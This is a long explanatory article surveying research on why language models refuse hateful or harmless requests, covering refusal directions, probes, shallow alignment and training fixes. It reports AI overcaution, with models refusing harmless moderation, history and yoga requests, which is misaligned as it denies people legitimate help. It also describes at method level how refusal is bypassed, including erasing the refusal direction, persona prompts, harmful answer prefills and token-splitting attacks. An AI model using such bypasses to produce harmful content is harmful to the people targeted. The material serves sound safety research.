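The ratios for nationality and religion were above 1 in all nine models. A ratio of 1.63 for nationality means, roughly, that models refused posts about nationality 63 percent more often than the average post. The ratio doesn't adjust for toxicity, so part of the difference could be because posts about nationality were more hateful.

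Toxicity did matter, since for nearly every model and dataset the refused posts had a higher average toxicity score than the dataset as a whole. Swearing seemed to matter less. In HateXplain, the dataset with the highest refusal rates, about 20 percent of refused posts contained a swear word, compared with 50 to 60 percent in the other two datasets. Sentence length and grammatical complexity had no consistent effect.

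This counts against the idea that models simply react to rude words. But Im and colleagues didn't report how many posts in each full dataset contained swear words, so 20 percent could still be more than expected. The models could also be reacting to other words. HateXplain contains more names of groups than the other datasets, and the researchers think this is why models refused it most. The program that scored toxicity may also respond to such names.

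Translation had a much larger effect. When the researchers translated HateXplain posts into Chinese, had GPT-4o mini rewrite them and translated the results back, refusals fell from 11.8 to 1.1 percent. The task was the same, which suggests that refusal depended on the language of the post. But the translation may have softened some posts. Im and colleagues also suspect that low refusal rates in Chinese reflect a failure to recognise toxic text rather than better judgement.

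### How harmless phrases become tied to refusal

Röttger and colleagues suspected that words like "killing" appeared mostly in harmful requests in Llama 2's training data, but they couldn't check because Meta hadn't published the data. More recent experiments avoid this problem by training models on known examples.

Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* that harmful requests contain harmless parts, which they call "refusal triggers". For example, someone who wants help with a fake testimonial video might write "Can you help me" and "create a video". Training pairs the whole request with a refusal, so the model can learn to associate refusal with those phrases as well as with the deception.

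To test this, they had GPT-4o remove the harmful intent from each request in a training set and keep everything else. A request for ways to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents became one about opening the cabinet and retrieving documents legally. They also made three more versions, each less similar to the original. They then trained a version of Llama 3 with few restrictions, once on refusals alone and once on a mixture of refusals and ordinary answers.

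| Harmless version of the training request | Refused before training | After training on refusals only | After mixed training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful part removed | 3.6% | 100.0% | 71.4% |
| Close paraphrase | 3.2% | 100.0% | 70.6% |
| Up to one detail dropped | 3.2% | 99.6% | 64.3% |
| Several details dropped | 2.0% | 96.4% | 45.4% |

After the mixed training, refusals fell from 71 to 45 percent as the harmless requests became less like the harmful ones, which is what the theory predicts. The results after training on refusals alone are less informative, because that training may teach a model to refuse everything.

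But refusal triggers can't be the whole explanation. In another of Xue and colleagues' tests, the same model refused 96 percent of school maths problems after training on refusals and ordinary answers. Maths problems have little in common with requests to steal documents, so a lot of the over-refusal in these experiments looks indiscriminate. Commercial developers use far more varied training data, which probably makes this less common.

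The wording of refusals in the training data also affects how often a model refuses harmless requests. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) trained models on 1,024 ordinary examples and 256 harmful requests. In one version, the answer to each harmful request opened with a stock refusal sentence and then explained the problem. In another, the answer gave only the explanation. Llama 3.1 8B answered 39 percent of XSTest's harmless questions after training on the first version and 71 percent after training on the second. It answered 80 percent when the explanations in its training data named the specific act that the user had requested.

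Kim and Kim suggest that a stock sentence encourages the model to rely on superficial cues. The response to every harmful request opens the same way, so the model can predict that opening from any feature the requests share, including their vocabulary. An explanation of why counterfeiting is illegal, by contrast, depends on the content of the request. Removing the stock sentence had a small downside, as Llama's compliance with harmful requests rose from 2 to 6 percent on one test, though it stayed at 2 percent on another.

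Together, these experiments make it plausible that ordinary refusal training teaches models to refuse some requests because of their wording, even when every training example is correct. They also suggest that developers can reduce the problem by changing the data, for instance by training on matched harmful and harmless requests.

### Who bears the cost

Röttger and colleagues point out that over-refusal doesn't obviously cause harm itself, and that some of it may be worth accepting if it makes a model much safer. An unnecessary refusal is a minor nuisance for most users, but a bigger problem for people whose work or circumstances involve hateful text.

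If a platform's content moderators asked a model to rewrite 100,000 abusive posts, and it refused as often as GPT-4o mini did on HateXplain, they would get no usable rewrite for about 12,000 of them. Refused posts tend to be more toxic than average, so the moderators would have to read many of the worst ones themselves.

Researchers also lose data to such refusals. When Röttger and colleagues used GPT-4 to label other models' answers, it refused to classify 11 of the most extreme ones, which included instructions for murder and genocide. A study that dropped such cases would underestimate how much extreme material a model produces. Llama 2 refused eight of XSTest's 25 questions about historical events when it had its original system prompt. It wouldn't engage with questions that mentioned Hitler, but it explained his reasons for invading Poland once the researchers removed the system prompt.

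People targeted by hate can miss out on help because naming their group makes a refusal more likely. Im and colleagues' ratios suggest that someone who wants help with abuse about their nationality or religion will be refused more often than someone dealing with abuse about their body. Al Hasan and Biswas's results for harmless prompts about Jewish people suggest a similar pattern. None of these studies measured how the refusals affected people, so the size of the harm is unknown.

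Some refusals to rewrite a hateful post may not be mistakes, although Im and colleagues count them all as false refusals. A rewrite that removes the insults but keeps the meaning can still express contempt for a group, and it might get past a platform's filters. In that case the model has produced something like the poem in request C. OpenAI's argument that the user already has the text is weaker here, because a polite version could reach readers the original wouldn't.

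A model that labels a post as hateful, defines a slur or explains why a slogan caused harm adds no contempt to the material the user already has, so refusing these requests prevents very little harm.

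## What the model represents when it refuses or complies

A model that writes the contemptuous poem in request C may have missed the contempt behind the mild wording, or it may have detected the contempt and written the poem anyway. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* points out that refusal rates can't distinguish these two failures, which need different remedies. If the model missed the harm, its developer needs more or better safety data. If it detected the harm, the developer needs to repair the link between detection and refusal. Researchers have to examine the numbers inside the model to find out which failure occurred.

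### Probes and directions

A language model produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token at each layer. Researchers can train a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict a label such as "harmful" from these activations. If the probe works on new prompts, the activations carry information about the label, but the model may not use that information. A common measure of a probe's performance is the AUC, the chance that it scores a random harmful prompt higher than a random harmless one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect probe gives 1.

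The information can also take the form of a direction, which researchers usually calculate as a difference of means:

*r* = (mean activations for harmful prompts) − (mean activations for harmless prompts).

Suppose a model had only two numbers per token. Two harmful prompts give (5, 4) and (7, 6), which average (6, 5). Two harmless prompts give (1, 3) and (3, 1), which average (2, 2). The direction *r* is the difference between these averages, (4, 3). Its length is 5, so the unit vector is (0.8, 0.6). A new prompt with activations (5, 5) has a projection of 0.8 × 5 + 0.6 × 5 = 7. The harmful average projects to 7.8 and the harmless average to 2.8, so the new prompt looks harmful because its projection is closer to 7.8.

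Researchers can then change the activations to see whether the model's behaviour changes. Adding (4, 3) to the harmless average turns it into the harmful one. Erasing the direction from the new prompt means subtracting 7 × (0.8, 0.6), which leaves (−0.6, 0.8), whose projection onto the direction is zero. If erasing the direction stops the model from refusing, the direction affects refusal and isn't just correlated with it.

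### One refusal direction or many

The refusal direction comes from *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), by Arditi, Obeso and colleagues. They studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they compared the activations for 128 harmful instructions with those for 128 harmless ones, at the tokens between the end of the user's request and the start of the answer. They tried the candidate directions from every layer and kept the most effective one.

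The unmodified models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests. Erasing the direction stopped most of these refusals, and the models wrote unsafe answers instead. Adding the direction made them refuse harmless requests. For example, Gemma 7B refused to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

The direction didn't always fully explain whether a model refused. On another test set, Llama 2 7B gave harmful answers to 79.9 percent of requests after a permanent version of the same edit, but only 22.6 percent when it also had its default system prompt. The system prompt made little difference to Qwen 7B. Arditi and colleagues suspect that the two families respond differently to system prompts in general.

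Later studies found that more than one direction controls refusal. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) identified regions of up to five dimensions in which every direction controls refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) calculated separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of hate speech and of requests that a model can't fulfil. The cosine similarity between these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, so they overlapped only partly. Yet pushing the activations along any of them had much the same effect, raising refusals of both harmful and harmless requests. The choice of direction mainly changed how the model refused, for instance by citing a policy or by asking for missing information.

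Erasing a direction had a more selective effect. When Joad and colleagues erased the direction for safety refusals, the models still refused about 30 to 50 percent of requests that were incomplete or beyond their abilities. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) found a similar result in Gemma 2 9B, where removing one component of the refusal direction cut refusals of harmful requests from 100 to 55 percent but left refusals of questions about the model itself at 100 percent. Removing another component mostly turned formal refusals of those questions into polite deflections.

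Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, broke the activations of two models into smaller features. They found that refusal depended on many of these features, including some that switched on only when the researchers removed others. Some concerned harm and violence, but most seemed to concern punctuation or programming. This could mean refusal depends on trivial cues, though the researchers think the automatic descriptions of the features may be wrong.

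None of this settles whether refusal is surface-level or semantic. The models refused nearly all of Arditi and colleagues' harmful prompts and answered the harmless ones, so the direction found from those prompts could represent harm, the decision to refuse, or both.

### Harm and refusal as separate signals

To separate harm from refusal, researchers need harmful requests that a model accepts and harmless ones that it refuses. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, collected both kinds and read the activations at the last token of the user's request and the last token of the whole prompt. Formatting tokens that mark the end of the user's turn lie between these two positions. Models refused far fewer harmful requests without these tokens, which had suggested that the tokens are important for refusal.

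At the last token of the request, the model's representations grouped requests by whether they were harmful, even when the model went on to accept a harmful request or refuse a harmless one. At the end of the prompt, they grouped requests by whether the model would refuse. So a model that refuses to explain a racist slogan (request D) may already have represented the request as harmless.

Zhao and colleagues calculated a harmfulness direction at the last token of the request. Adding it made models refuse harmless requests, but so did adding the refusal direction. To tell the two directions apart, the researchers described a request to the model and asked whether the request could cause harm, allowing only "Certainly" or "No" as answers. For a request about baking a cake, the model answered "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction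 generally left it at "No".

A reader of Zhao and colleagues' post on the forum LessWrong objected that answering "No" isn't declining to answer. The researchers replied that the refusal direction may work shallowly, by eliciting words that signal refusal in context. In an example from their conference slides, the model first answered "Certainly" when the request was about making a bomb, and adding the refusal direction changed this to "No". That fits their explanation, since the direction probably pushed the model towards a negative word rather than made it represent bombs as harmless. The harmfulness direction provides stronger evidence because it made the model refuse in one setting and say "Certainly" in the other.

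Refusal also seems to depend on only part of what a model represents about right and wrong. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, swapped parts of OLMo 3 7B's activations between the requests in 42 matched pairs. Refusal responded to a narrow harm signal, and about three quarters of what influenced it lay outside the activations associated with moral judgement. A model like this could represent a contemptuous poem as wrong without that affecting whether it writes the poem. But the main experiment covered only one model, and in a smaller check, refusal in Llama 3.1 8B drew on moral content more broadly.

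### Training the two signals to move together

In *HARC* (July 2026), Chua, Wu and colleagues extended Zhao's analysis to the answer and found the same structure in five model families. They calculated harm and refusal directions for the prompt and another pair for the first 32 tokens of the answer. The separation between harm and refusal directions depends on the layer. In Llama 3.1 8B, the prompt's two directions were closely aligned around layer 12 and nearly perpendicular in late layers.

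The researchers then examined successful attacks of three known kinds. Prompts that gave the model a persona weakened only the refusal signal, prompts that reworded the request weakened only the harm signal, and prompts that hid the request in computer code weakened both. Once the model had begun a harmful answer to the persona or reworded prompts, both signals became strong, apparently too late to stop it. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) likewise found that the harm signal grew clearer as a harmful answer went on.

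The new wording may have weakened the refusal signal by concealing the harm, or it may have softened the request enough that a weaker signal was correct. Oddly, these prompts still activated the refusal direction, yet the models complied. So the refusal signal at the end of the prompt doesn't alone determine whether a model complies.

HARC, short for Harmfulness-And-Refusal Coupling, is a training method that strengthens both signals on harmful prompts. Let *p*ₕ be the cosine similarity between the prompt's activations and the harm direction, and *p*ᵣ the same for refusal. For a harmful prompt, the penalty is

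*L* = max(0, *m* − *p*ₕ) + max(0, *m* − *p*ᵣ),

where *m* is the target. With a target of 0.5, a prompt with *p*ₕ = 0.6 and *p*ᵣ = 0.1 has a penalty of 0.4, all of it from the missing refusal signal. For harmless prompts, the method penalises any positive value of either signal. It applies the same rules to the answer.

Chua and colleagues compared HARC with several alternatives, including RepBend, which also reshapes activations, and ordinary training on example refusals. The table gives the average success rate of four attacks, the share of XSTest's harmless questions that the model refused, and the average score on five tests of general ability.

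| Model | Training | Attack success | Harmless questions refused | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Original | 43.0% | 10.9% | 0.668 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Example refusals | 15.7% | 23.9% | 0.647 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | RepBend | 7.8% | 87.8% | 0.551 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | HARC | 9.2% | 3.5% | 0.670 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Original | 63.2% | 9.1% | 0.714 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Example refusals | 25.7% | 33.9% | 0.630 |
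| Qwen 2.5 7B | RepBend | 1.9% | 100.0% | 0.462 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | HARC | 13.3% | 2.6% | 0.717 |

HARC cut attack success by more than three quarters and also reduced over-refusal on XSTest. This is impressive because most safety training in the comparison improved safety but increased refusals of harmless requests. HARC strengthens refusal and a signal of harm together, so its improvement on both measures suggests that refusal is connected to that signal.

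The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of coupling, though. Unlike ordinary training on refusals, HARC also includes a term that keeps the model's answers to harmless prompts close to the original model's. That term may account for some of the drop in over-refusal. The penalty rewards both signals on the same prompts, but nothing in it makes refusal depend on harm.

HARC helped least where the model had little harm signal to strengthen. The success rate of the attack that hides requests in code fell only from 35 to 29 percent against Llama and from 42 to 34 percent against Qwen. Someone with access to the model's parameters could undo the training with about 160 harmful examples. The main results don't separate hate speech from other subjects.

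### Actual harm against alarming words

Kwon (2026), in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, tested whether refusal in Qwen 2.5 1.5B follows a prompt's harmfulness or its vocabulary. Kwon sorted existing prompts into four groups of 120 by whether they were harmful and whether they contained words from a fixed list of alarming words. A probe scored each prompt for harm from 0 to 1.

| Prompts | Refused | Average harm score |
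|---|---|---|
| Harmful, alarming words | 100% | 0.98 |
| Harmful, no alarming words | 100% | 0.98 |
| Harmless, alarming words | 59% | 0.23 |
| Harmless, plain | 8% | 0.04 |

The model refused harmful prompts at the same rate whether or not they contained alarming words, and the harm scores were also the same. This is good evidence that alarming words are not the only cause of refusal. But the model also refused most of the harmless prompts that contained alarming words, although their harm scores were low. Something other than the measured harm signal seems to have triggered those refusals.

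Refusal rates can't rise above 100 percent, so an effect of alarming words on harmful prompts might not have shown up in this model. Kwon therefore repeated the test on SmolLM2 1.7B, which refuses less. It refused 66 percent of harmful prompts with alarming words, 59 percent of harmful prompts without them, and 12 percent of harmless prompts with them. Kwon treats the seven-point gap as a small but real effect of vocabulary. If each group again had 120 prompts, chance alone would produce a gap that large more than a quarter of the time.

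Kwon also fitted a logistic regression, in which a weight of *b* multiplies the odds of refusal by *e*^*b*. SmolLM2's weights were 2.83 for harm and 0.55 for alarming words, which multiply the odds by about 17 and 1.7. Qwen's were 5.12 and 2.20. The size of Qwen's harm weight is less informative than it looks, because an unrestricted regression has no finite best value for that weight when a model refuses every harmful prompt.

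The harmful prompts all came from one dataset, AdvBench, so the comparison between them is fairly clean. Among the harmless prompts, all the alarming ones were XSTest questions and all the plain ones were general instructions from a dataset called Alpaca. Kwon therefore regards the gap between 59 and 8 percent as an upper limit on the effect of alarming words. A fixed word list also misses words that influence refusal without looking dangerous, and the study that ranked 71,583 words found that such words are hard to guess.

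The rest of Kwon's paper concerns a known attack that interferes with the start of the answer and leaves the prompt unchanged. In Qwen 2.5 1.5B, refusals of harmful prompts fell from 100 to 3 percent, while the harm score at the end of the prompt stayed at about 0.98. The attack couldn't have changed this score, because the model computes it before the attack takes effect, but the score shows that the model had built a strong harm signal for requests it then fulfilled. Kwon found the same in four models with up to 3.8 billion parameters and in a 14-billion-parameter model.

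The harm signal still had some influence. When Kwon weakened the attack so that the model refused 41 prompts and complied with 29, the harm score predicted which prompts the model refused with an AUC of 0.63 to 0.72. Adding the harm direction back during the answer raised refusals to 48 percent, compared with 14 percent for random directions of equal size.

An earlier version of the paper concluded that refusal depends on a feature separate from harm, because the two directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1. Kwon withdrew this conclusion after finding that refusals of harmless but alarming questions had lowered the value. Zhao and colleagues report a similar value for Llama 2. They used different directions, so their result may not have the same error, but their experiments that changed the model's activations are better evidence of separation than the low cosine similarity.

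Kwon worked alone on small open models and counted refusals by searching for stock phrases, which can miss some refusals and count some compliant answers as refusals. But Kwon also checked the content of answers under the attack and found that 94 percent of the non-refusals were coherent harmful text.

### Do probes read meaning?

All this evidence depends on the "harm" signal being about harm. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) argue in *False Sense of Security* that probes mostly pick up superficial patterns. Their probes were more than 98 percent accurate on prompts like those in the training data. But a simple classifier that counted words and short phrases scored between 84 and 100 percent on the same kind of data, so the task hadn't required much understanding. On harmful prompts from other datasets, the probes' accuracy fell below 45 percent in every case and to zero in one.

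The researchers also had GPT-4o replace the harmful part of each prompt with something harmless and keep the rest, for example by changing "bomb" to "bread". The probes classified most of the resulting prompts as harmful. When GPT-4o paraphrased these harmless prompts, the probes classified 83 to 100 percent of them correctly. The probes had apparently learned the typical phrasing of the harmful dataset.

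A probe learns whatever separates its two training sets most easily, and here phrasing was enough to separate them. This seriously weakens any claim that rests on a high probe score alone, but it doesn't show that the model lacks a representation of harm.

XSTest is a harder test because its harmful and harmless questions share alarming words. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) trained probes on it and compared them with a text-only classifier. The probes outperformed the classifier in every comparison across four models, by an average of 0.15 to 0.20 in AUC. On OR-Bench, their advantage shrank to between 0.03 and 0.20, and they flagged 29 to 42 percent of harmless prompts that sounded dangerous. The activations therefore seem to carry some information beyond alarming words, but a probe that extracts it from one dataset doesn't reliably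 do so from another.

Kwon's probe has the same weakness. It gave XSTest's harmful questions an average score of only 0.49, compared with 0.97 for AdvBench prompts. It flagged only 12 percent of XSTest's harmless questions, whereas Wang and Wei's probes flagged 40 to 80 percent, but training it on several sources raised its false-alarm rate to 64 percent. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in LLMs through Subconcept Probing* (2025) found that the words that most strongly activate harm probes include harmless ones such as "say" and "top".

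Probes that predict compliance generalise poorly too. Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, trained such probes on 10,800 attempts to get past refusals, using 35 methods. The probes were at least 70 percent accurate on methods they were trained on, but often did worse than guessing on a method absent from their training data. Different ways of changing a prompt may therefore get past refusal through different internal mechanisms.

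### The first words of an answer

A model that detects harm must still write a refusal, one token at a time. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) call safety training "shallow" when it mainly changes the first few tokens of an answer. Llama 2 7B began 96 percent of its answers to 330 harmful instructions with one of two stock phrases.

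These openings strongly affect whether the rest of the answer is harmful. Without refusal training, the base version of Llama 2 7B gave harmful answers 68.6 percent of the time. When the researchers made its answers begin with a stock refusal, the rate fell to between 2 and 16 percent, depending on the phrase. The model had learned from pretraining alone to continue a refusal once it had begun. In the opposite test, the researchers began the answers of refusal-trained models with the first few tokens of a harmful text, and the share of harmful answers rose from nearly zero to more than half.

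Qi and colleagues measured how much training had changed each token's probabilities with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

*D* = Σ *P*(*t*) ln(*P*(*t*)/*Q*(*t*)),

where *P* is the trained model's probability for token *t*, *Q* is the base model's, and the sum covers all tokens. If training raises the chance of an apologetic first word from 10 to 90 percent, and there is only one alternative, *D* is about 1.76. If it changes a later choice from 60:40 to 50:50, *D* is about 0.02. In Llama 2 and Gemma, the divergence on harmful answers was much higher for the first few tokens than for the rest.

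The researchers attribute this to the training data, because people rarely write examples in which an assistant begins a harmful answer and then stops. A model that always opens with a refusal also never produces a harmful beginning for preference training to penalise. However, training can also affect later parts of an answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that training in stages suppressed unsafe text about three times as much in total as standard preference training, and that most of this advantage persisted well into the answer.

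"Shallow" describes where in the answer a refusal takes effect, and "surface-level" describes what in the request triggers it, so a refusal can be shallow without being surface-level. A model could correctly represent what the user wants, yet whether it refuses could still depend entirely on the first word of its answer. Such a model would refuse request C as reliably as request B, but an unlikely first word, picked at random, could still lead it to write the poem.

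*Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (Wang, Dravid and colleagues, October 2026) shows that the opening of an answer can make a model refuse without any refusal training. The researchers gave the base version of Olmo 3 7B fixed openings for its answers to the harmful and harmless requests in XSTest. An apologetic opening made it refuse both kinds. Another opening, which they had originally found to improve its maths, made it refuse more selectively, much as the finished chat models do. With that opening, 0.2 percent of its answers to harmful requests were harmful. When the researchers kept the opening's word but changed the punctuation and spacing around it, 42.4 percent were harmful.

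The researchers traced such effects to the training data. One word opened 83 percent of the synthetic examples of step-by-step reasoning. When they replaced it with "chicken" throughout part of the training data, "chicken" became an effective opening for maths problems. They didn't repeat this edit for refusal, so the explanation is less certain for refusal than for maths. The base model may also have seen refusals in its synthetic training data.

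Reblitz-Richardson found that the refusal direction in the same family of models was mostly new after later training, with a cosine similarity of only 0.155 to its nearest counterpart in the base model. The two findings are compatible. The base model could already distinguish many harmful requests from harmless ones and write suitable refusals, and later training may have built a new mechanism that makes it refuse harmful requests by default.

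### Two arguments and three claims

The case for semantic refusal needs three claims, and people who say that a model "knows" a request is harmful often run them together:

1. The model detects harm, so its activations carry information about what the user wants beyond the wording.
2. That detection causes refusal.
3. Refusal survives when the user rewords the request.

The case for surface-level refusal also has three premises:

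1. Wording alone changes how often the model refuses.
2. It does so without changing the model's estimate of harm.
3. The effect is large enough to decide whether the model provides harmful content.

| Premise | Supporting results | Results that weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| The model detects harm | Zhao and colleagues: harmful requests group together even when the model accepts them | *False Sense of Security*: probes often learn phrasing |
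| Detection causes refusal | Zhao and colleagues: adding the harmfulness direction produces refusals | Kwon: a strong harm signal can accompany compliance |
| Refusal survives rewording | The August 2026 study: no rewording consistently raised harmful answers | The verse study: harmful answers rose from 8 to 43 percent |
| Wording alone changes refusal | The word-ranking study: accepted synonyms lowered refusals of harmless prompts | Kwon: alarming words made no difference to Qwen's refusals of harmful prompts |
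| Wording bypasses the estimate of harm | Kwon: Qwen refused most harmless alarming prompts despite low harm scores | The same score may be unreliable outside the probe's training data |
| Wording decides whether harmful content appears | The verse study | The word-ranking study: synonyms added little harmful content |

There is reasonable evidence that open models detect harm in plain requests. The evidence that this detection causes refusal is also fairly good, since adding a harm signal makes models refuse. But detection is clearly not sufficient for refusal, because a persona or a few words at the start of the answer can outweigh it. The claim that detection survives rewording has the weakest support. Experiments on detection can't establish it, because results from a probe trained on plain requests may not apply to a request in verse.

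The two arguments are partly compatible. A model can refuse partly because it detects harm and partly because the request contains an alarming word, and Kwon's results for Qwen look like this mixture. Such a model would refuse request B for either reason. It would refuse request C only if it still detected the contempt strongly enough to refuse for that reason alone, and it might refuse request D because of the quoted slogan.

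If the model writes the poem in request C, its activations could help explain why. A weak harm signal would suggest that it didn't detect the contempt, while a strong one would suggest that it did but that this didn't trigger a refusal. Chua and colleagues' attacks include examples of both, but these were deliberate attacks rather than politely worded requests for hateful verse. The verse study recorded what models wrote, not what they represented. A direct test would train a probe on requests other than B and C, have human raters check that B and C ask for the same thing, and compare the harm signals across hundreds of such pairs.

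## Attempts to make refusal follow meaning

HARC works on a model's internal signals of harm and refusal, but most other remedies change its training examples. To limit over-refusal, several of them add harmless requests that closely resemble the harmful ones.

### Matched pairs

The two prompts in a matched pair share a topic and as much vocabulary as possible, but differ in what the user asks for. In one, the user might ask for a slogan that demeans a religious group, and in the other, where such slogans came from. If the model has to refuse the first and answer the second, a rule based on their shared words does not fit the training data.

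López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026), in *Safety for Whom?*, wanted Qwen3 8B to refuse requests for political propaganda and targeted manipulation but still answer factual questions about the same election. First, they instructed the model to refuse about 40,000 harmful requests and collected its refusals as training data. They checked each refusal with WildGuard, a guard model (a language model that acts as a filter). After one attempt, 20 percent of the requests still had no acceptable refusal. Repeated attempts with firmer instructions cut this to 0.2 percent.

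Training on the fuller set of refusals alone raised the model's refusal rate for harmful political requests from 9.5 to 84.8 percent. Unsafe answers on three general safety tests fell from 26.3 to 0.1 percent, even though the training data was all about politics. But the model also refused 74 percent of XSTest's harmless questions, up from 2 percent. López-Ávila and colleagues concede that they can't separate the gain in safety from the rise in over-refusal.

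They then had a program turn each harmful request into a harmful paraphrase and a harmless request on the same topic. In one comparison, based on the single-attempt refusals, they added about 5,000 of the harmless requests to the training data and penalised the model for departing from its original answers to them. The table gives refusal rates on 1,539 new pairs.

| Half of the pair | Refused without the added data | Refused with it |
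|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 32.9% | 4.2% |
| Harmful | 91.9% | 87.7% |

For every 100 requests of each kind, the model answered about 29 more harmless ones and failed to refuse about four more harmful ones. If both kinds are equally common, this is an improvement unless failing to refuse a harmful request is at least seven times as bad as refusing a harmless one. If only one request in ten is harmful, that threshold rises to about 62 times.

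The same program wrote the training and test pairs, and the researchers didn't fully check for near-duplicates between the two sets, so the model may do worse on requests that people write. The test also doesn't compare the harmful paraphrases with their originals, so it can't measure how often rewording alone changes the model's decision. The researchers built a similar dataset about religion, which would be closer to request B, but didn't use it in their experiments.

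The source of the harmless answers also affected how often the model refused. When the researchers added general harmless requests with answers from an outside dataset, the model refused 15.2 percent of XSTest's harmless questions. Replacing those answers with the model's own lowered the rate to 5.2 percent but modestly increased unsafe answers.

### A filter trained on pairs

*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a technical report from Astroware AI, applies the same idea to a guard model that checks prompts before they reach the main model. The guard model's written rules cover 29 kinds of harmful request, including hate speech, and divide them into much narrower subcategories. For every harmful subcategory, the developers wrote a harmless counterpart with similar vocabulary and one of nine legitimate purposes, such as historical, legal or etymological study. These counterparts represent prompts like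 Request D, which asks for an explanation of a racist slogan.

The developers also applied the same role-play framings and computer formatting to harmful and harmless prompts, so that the guard would not learn to treat the framing or formatting as a sign of danger. They kept each pair, along with its translations and variants, entirely in the training data or entirely in the test data, because the guard might otherwise pass a test by recognising a topic from training.

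The smaller version of HaloGuard, with 0.8 billion parameters, wrongly flagged 4.3 percent of harmless prompts and missed 9.5 percent of harmful ones across seven English tests. Its average F1, a score that combines the share of harmful prompts caught with the share of flags that are correct, was 90.9 out of 100. The best competing guard scored 87.0 with about nine times as many parameters. But HaloGuard also had 1.26 million prompts and many other design features, and the main comparison doesn't include a version without the pairs, so it can't show how much they contributed.

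Astroware argues that most of the missed prompts weren't harmful. When it reviewed 1,420 errors against its own rules, it classed 77 percent of the apparent misses as labelling mistakes in the tests, which would reduce the miss rate to 3.1 percent. Its examples include requests for a joke about men and for 20 paraphrases of "I hate you". Treating these as harmless is reasonable, but the company was assessing its own work, and a developer with a broader definition of hate could disagree. HaloGuard also gives low scores to insults that contain no request, so it isn't a general detector of hateful text.

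For an early version of the guard, the developers had translated only the harmful prompts, so it learned to treat non-Latin writing as a sign of danger. It flagged the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" with near certainty. The developers then translated both the harmful and the harmless prompt in each pair into 46 languages.

That only partly solved the problem. On the company's multilingual test, the smaller version flagged 68.5 percent of harmless prompts in Indian and Nepali languages and 62.7 percent in Southeast Asian ones, compared with 22.1 percent in English. The developers blame a lack of training data, because harmful examples made up a smaller share of the data in those languages than in English. But the share was smaller still in Chinese, Japanese and Korean, where the guard flagged only 22.5 percent of harmless prompts, so this can't be the full explanation.

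### The same text in different tokens

Rewording a request can accidentally soften it, which makes many experiments on wording hard to interpret. *Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior* (Wolf, Kudriashov and Vaintrob, 2026) avoided this problem by changing only how the text was split into tokens, leaving every character the same.

Most text can be divided into tokens in many ways, but a program called a tokenizer always divides a given text the same way. It might turn "river" into one token, even though the model's vocabulary also contains "riv" and "er". Someone who can send tokens directly to the model can submit those two pieces instead, which gives it an unfamiliar sequence that spells the same word. This is possible with open models and some programming interfaces, but not in an ordinary chat window, where users can only type text.

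A single split usually has little effect. In the base version of OLMo 2 7B, the median split made a given continuation about 10 percent less likely. But splitting "river" in one sentence made the continuation about 56 times less likely.

Larger changes affected refusal. The chat version of OLMo 2 7B gave no unsafe answers to 200 harmful requests in their usual tokens. When the researchers split the requests into tokens at random, adding 21 to 40 tokens, 22.8 percent of attempts produced an unsafe answer. When a program searched for splits that would get past refusal, 40 percent did. These rates are probably too high, because a person checked 56 answers labelled unsafe in an earlier version of the test and found that only 39 complied with a harmful request. The text of each request was identical in every version, so this is an unusually pure example of surface-level refusal.

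A probe trained to separate harmful from harmless requests detected all 63 harmful test requests in their usual tokens, 60 percent after random splits, and 32 percent after the searched splits. The accuracy of a probe for the request's topic fell from 76 to 59 percent after the searched splits, and by just as much after random splits. This suggests that the search weakened the model's signal for refusal more than its representation of the topic. When the researchers added a refusal direction back to the activations, the model refused 79 percent of the requests that had got through, so it could still refuse, but the unfamiliar tokens hadn't triggered refusal.

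To repair this, Wolf and colleagues used consistency training, in which a model learns to treat different forms of a text alike:

1. A frozen copy of the model reads a request in its usual tokens and writes an answer.
2. The model in training reads the same request in its usual tokens and in eight random splits.
3. For each version, the program measures how far the model's probabilities for the answer differ from the frozen copy's, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence.
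4. Training reduces the average of three of these differences, *L* = (*d*₀ + *d*ₐ + *d*ᵦ)/3, where *d*₀ comes from the usual tokens and *d*ₐ and *d*ᵦ are the two largest from the random splits.

The model needs no labels for harmful requests, because it only has to reproduce its own earlier behaviour. The table compares this method with others.

| Further training of OLMo 2 7B | Unsafe answers after searched splits | Harmless XSTest questions refused |
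|---|---|---|
| None | 40.0% | 6.5% |
| Copying its own answers, usual tokens only | 32.5% | 10.2% |
| Example answers and refusals, random splits | 2.0% | 23.5% |
| Consistency training on probabilities | 2.0% | 6.8% |
| Consistency training on internal activations | 3.8% | 6.4% |

In this model, consistency training nearly removed the weakness without increasing over-refusal. The 23.5 percent result for training on example answers may be high by chance, since two repeats gave 9.2 and 11.0 percent.

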